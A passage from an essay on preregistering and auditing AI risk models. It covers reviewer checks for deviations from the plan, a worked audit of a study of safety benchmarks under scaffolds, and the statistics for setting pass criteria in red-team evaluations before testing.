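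An urgent warning should not wait even that long. Suppose the $26.0 million estimate is right and the experts need a month to confirm it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the chance of at least one successful attack in that month is about 37%. The lock is meant to prevent bias in the estimate, and people can act on a warning without an estimate. A defender who learns how the second route works can start closing it, and would gain little from knowing whether the total is $16.8 million or $26.0 million.

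Even the strict rules for clinical trials leave room for this. The FDA draft recommends statistical methods that let researchers depart from their expected rule, for example by choosing the lower of two equally effective doses if the higher one raises an unexpected safety concern. A plan for a risk model should go further and put the exception in writing:

> Anyone on the project who learns of a serious and immediate danger will tell the company's security team and the responsible authority the same day, with whatever evidence exists. Nothing in this plan delays such a warning, which does not need a new estimate and does not count as a deviation.

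People may still hesitate to report a danger, because a company that reveals one before it has a fix could be sued or damage its reputation. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. The full details of an attack should go only to people who can help stop it.

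Someone could abuse this exception by calling an ordinary revision urgent to publish an alarming total that no reviewer has seen. The warning should therefore describe the evidence and label any figure as provisional, and the modeller should begin the normal revision procedure within a week.

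## Checking whether the plan was kept and whether it helped

Rules for locking and revising a plan matter only if somebody later compares the plan with the finished estimate. This reviewer needs the locked plan, the log of totals and changes, the code, the experts' original answers and the final report. The checks go in this order:

1. Compare the dates of the lock, the first expert's answer and the first calculated total.
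2. Match every item in the plan to the report, and every result in the report to the plan.
3. List all the deviations, including any that the builder did not disclose.
4. Rerun the model as planned.
5. Ask whether each deviation moved the estimate towards the result that the builder or the funder wanted.

The plan has to be locked before the first answer is given, and the reviewer should get both dates from someone other than the builder. Many AI researchers keep their plans in Git, a system that records every version of a file. But Git takes its dates from the author's computer, which the author can set to any date. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, kept its plans in a code repository but left out the identifiers of the recorded versions to keep the researchers anonymous. That is a fair reason, but readers cannot check the dates until the researchers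 release the identifiers.

For the second check, a good example to follow is *IatroBench* (2026), an earlier study by Gringras of medical information that language models leave out. It includes a table that compares the registered plan with what Gringras did. The plan excluded pilot data from the main analyses, yet 540 of the 785 scores from the structured evaluation came from a pilot. Only 245 of the 3,600 responses in the main run received such a score. Someone who knew only that the study was preregistered would have missed this. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing registrations with papers, which might save reviewers some work.

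Builders tend to disclose the deviations they consider important. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, discloses that its researchers replaced the language model they had registered for extracting data. A register, available to readers on request, lists smaller deviations that the paper says do not meaningfully affect the results. A reviewer should request it, because deciding which deviations matter is the reviewer's job.

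*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how audits of AI benchmarks go wrong, handled one deviation from its plan particularly well. The researchers dropped a planned check by human raters. As the plan specified for that case, they gave their measure a more modest name and withdrew the claims that had depended on the check.

### Rerunning the toy model

Suppose that the toy model's experts put the four steps at 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The report gives an expected damage of $9.6 million, just inside the $10 million tolerance. The reviewer finds three deviations. The builder halved the leak to 0.5%, dropped an expert with high answers, which lowered the fourth step to 0.28, and switched to a different benchmark, which raised the first step to 0.62. With 40 attempts a year and $5 million of damage per success, the reruns give:

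| Version | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| As planned | $10.9 million |
| Only the smaller leak | $9.96 million |
| Only the dropped expert | $10.3 million |
| Only the new benchmark | $11.2 million |
| All three, as reported | $9.6 million |

Under the planned model, the estimate would have been outside the tolerance and the release would have stopped. Reducing the leak is the only change that brings the estimate within the tolerance by itself, so the reviewer should spend the most time on the reason for that change.

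The number of deviations in each direction is weaker evidence. If honest deviations are equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, there is a 50% chance that at least two out of three will lower it. The chance that all five out of five will lower it is only about 3% (0.5⁵), so that result would be harder to attribute to luck.

A deviation from the plan can be justified even if it helps the model's builder. Sarfati and Vilfort quote researchers who studied sleep in Chennai and had registered daily net savings as their main measure of saving. Participants made large withdrawals just before the study ended, so the researchers considered deposits a better measure. A reviewer could confirm the withdrawals without knowing what effect sleep had, accept the change, and still ask to see the result for net savings.

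Some deviations make a rerun impossible. If the builder split a step after the lock and the experts estimated only the two parts, nobody has the estimate for the original step that the planned model requires. The reviewer then has to report the effect of the change as unknown. A builder can avoid this by asking the experts to estimate the original step as well.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | How to check | Possible innocent reason |
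|---|---|---|
| The plan is too vague to break | Have two people apply each rule separately and compare their choices. | The builder had never written a plan before. |
| Runs are missing | Compare the log with the number of runs in the plan and with the bill from the AI company. | Some runs crashed. |
| A scenario has disappeared | Compare the two lists, and ask for any estimate of the missing scenario. | No suitable expert was available. |
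| The lock came after elicitation began | Ask the experts when they first received the questions. | The builder was testing the wording on a few people. |

The toy model's protocol requires 20 runs of each of two language models, 40 in total. If the log contains only 34 runs, or the bill covers 100, the difference needs an explanation.

Vagueness is the most serious of these signs because it defeats the other checks. If the plan says only that the modeller will use "relevant benchmarks", any benchmark fits and there are no deviations to disclose. A specific plan with eight disclosed deviations may therefore have constrained the modeller far more than a vague plan with none.

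### A worked audit: *Safety Under Scaffolding*

Gringras published the deviations from the plan for *Safety Under Scaffolding* in enough detail for a reader to audit the study. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds (software that wraps a language model in extra steps), and analysed 60,112 scored evaluations.

The log has nine entries. Four are marked as resolved because the final version follows the plan. The other five concern the number of specifications, the statistical model, the limit on response length, the choice of AI models and the restriction to short prompts. The specifications fell furthest short of the plan. Of the 29 planned analytic choices, the main curve varied three and the exploratory curve nine. The limit on response length was a configuration error.

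The plan named five AI models, and Gringras added a sixth, Mistral Large 2. The paper doesn't repeat its main tests without Mistral, but its results for each model allow a rough check. The scaffold that splits up questions lowered safety by 7.3 percentage points with all six models, and by about 7.5 without Mistral. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points with all six, but by only about 0.2 or 0.3 without Mistral. So the main finding holds without Mistral, but most of the two smaller effects comes from that added model.

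There was also a possible conflict of interest, because Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the main decline shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the two smaller declines are no longer statistically significant. Gringras reports this and asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

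The most instructive deviation concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras registered 500 questions to measure it, but they came from the wrong part of a collection published by Anthropic. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism. After data collection had begun, Gringras registered an addendum with 500 new questions, in which a user expresses an opinion and the model can agree or disagree. Gringras kept the old questions in the study as a test of factual recall.

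Preregistration did not prevent this mistake, because a plan can specify the wrong measure, but it did make the correction visible. Anyone can read the old questions and see, without knowing the results, that they don't measure sycophancy. A reviewer would still want to know which results Gringras had seen before choosing the new questions. The main finding does not depend on the new questions, because six of the 18 main specifications leave sycophancy out and the decline also appears in those six.

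The plan was more useful for scoring. Gringras had registered a language model as the judge of whether other models had refused a request, but an earlier version of the paper used a simpler method based on keywords. The final version used the registered judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For instance, it found that 39.3% of the intermediate steps leaked information, while the judge found 4.4%. One of DeepSeek's scores fell by 14.2 points under the keyword method but rose by 3.6 under the judge.

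Gringras found a bug in a side experiment by reading the responses beside their scores, after both the plan and the specification curve had failed to reveal it. The scoring code searched for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so when a response began "I can determine that...", the code recorded "I" as the answer. Fixing the code reduced the gap between two pieces of agent software from 48 points to 15. A reviewer of a risk model should likewise read some of the experts' original answers and follow them through to the total.

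If a plan names a benchmark as a key risk indicator but doesn't specify the question format and scoring method, it leaves open a choice that can change the score substantially. Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, each with its own scoring method, changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks.

The study is much weaker evidence about the rest of a risk model. It measured traits such as bias and truthfulness, not the ability to carry out an attack, and it doesn't show how much an expert's probability would change if a score changed by 10 points. Gringras could also rescore the saved responses when a method turned out to be poor, whereas a modeller who discovers a badly worded question has to go back to the experts. Nobody ran the same study without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan improved the results.

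### Registering what would count as a pass

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes that before companies decide whether to release a system, they preregister the categories of harm, the rates of harm the test should be able to detect, how they will sample prompts, and the criteria for the decision.

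The reason is that a clean result can mean very different things. Suppose that 520 prompts produce no harmful output. If the system responds harmfully to a share p of such prompts, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)⁵²⁰

This is 0.5% if the true rate is one in 100, but 59% if it is one in 1,000. The test is therefore good evidence against the first rate and almost none against the second. A company that sets its target rate after the test can choose one that the test could rule out.

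The standard of proof is just as easy to adjust. Kaur compares a harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as high, and measures how far n clean prompts shift the odds between them:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at one in 100 and 520 prompts, Λ is 0.073, so the odds that the system has the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. The result would pass if the company required a factor of 10 and fail if it required 100. Kaur derives the required value of Λ from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

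τ = 1/(L × O)

L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. If L is 100 and the odds are even, τ is 0.01, and the company needs 915 clean prompts.

These figures treat the prompts as independent, but testers often write many variations on one template. If each template has ten versions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The plan also has to define a trial. Kaur points out that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report does not give the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

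Kaur's criteria fit a risk model well where a red-team result sets a parameter. The formulas do not cover whether the test prompts resemble what real attackers would write, so the modeller has to justify that assumption separately.

### Whether preregistration works

Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies published with a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found slightly better practice in a small sample, where four papers (28%) had either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation.

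Fear may be part of the explanation. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said they had encountered this problem. If reviewers of risk models treat every disclosed deviation as a fault, builders will disclose fewer of them.

Economists have tested whether preregistration affects the results themselves. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021. They found no meaningful difference between preregistered and other studies, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. The published version (2024) adds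 that many registrations had no such plan, or too little detail to constrain the researchers. This suggests that a dated registry entry for a risk model achieves little unless it includes something like the toy model's one-page plan.

Comparisons of preregistered and other studies in psychology conflict. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* found a median effect of 0.16 (measured as a correlation) in preregistered studies, well below the median for other studies. This difference would be expected if preregistration prevented exaggeration, but the two groups may also have investigated different questions. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) therefore compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer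 statistical errors. Vaccaro is more optimistic about the early evidence, but the comparison of related studies deserves more weight.

In all these studies, the researchers chose whether to preregister. Careful researchers may write more complete plans and also do less p-hacking, in which case the effect of their care would be mistaken for an effect of the plans.

An organiser could test directly whether locking the structure helps risk models. Teams would model the same harm with the same tolerance and a bonus for a low estimate, and a random half would have to lock their structures before estimating parameters. Suppose the teams without a lock understate the risk by 0.58 orders of magnitude, as they would by picking the lowest of five structures, and estimates otherwise vary by half an order of magnitude. About a dozen teams in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

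### The charge of unearned authority

The psychologist Richard Morey argues in the Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* that a plan can do harm if readers take it as a sign of quality. Morey thinks preregistration is useful but fears that if it becomes a "gold standard", researchers will settle for a standard test, a concern shared by the critics who warned of under-modelling. Researchers whose plan is already trusted have little incentive to keep looking for reasons to doubt the result, as a good scientist would.

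This could easily happen with a risk model. A builder who registered the assumption that all attackers are identical can answer any criticism by pointing out that they followed the plan, even if allowing attackers to differ in skill would triple the estimate.

Research on a kind of precognition shows that preregistration is only weak evidence that a conclusion is correct. *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli* combines experiments on whether people's bodies react in advance to events they should have no way to predict. The average effect was 0.31 in 14 preregistered studies and 0.24 in 22 others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most scientists would suspect a shared flaw in the experiments before accepting precognition, and preregistering the analysis would not remove such a flaw.

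One reader replied that researchers can still run extra checks, and that sharing the raw data lets others run them too. The more basic reply is that a plan can show when someone made a choice, but not whether the choice was good. Morey could accept this, since the complaint is about readers who expect a plan to show more. But people under pressure to approve or block a release are likely to expect more, so the reply answers the complaint only if the reviewer states this limit explicitly.

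A plan also shows little of what the builder tried before registering it. Vaccaro would have researchers disclose their pilot tests, much as the toy model's plan lists earlier totals, because published code shows only the final version. A detailed log may record this history better than a registration. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* describes using Git logs for models of learning and reasoning, because documenting one project would take dozens of registrations. A later critic can use the logs to revisit each decision, work out which models the modeller could have built, and test the final model against the strongest of them. A reviewer of a risk model can likewise use the builder's log to find the most plausible structure that the builder dropped and work out what result it would have given.

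The reviewer's statement should keep the history of the plan apart from the quality of the model. For the toy model, it could say:

The builder locked the plan on 1 December, before the first expert answered on 14 December. The reviewer found three deviations, one of them undisclosed. The planned model gives $10.9 million, while the reported version gives $9.6 million. The reviewer checked only whether the builder followed the plan, not whether a model with four steps and identical attackers describes the risk well.
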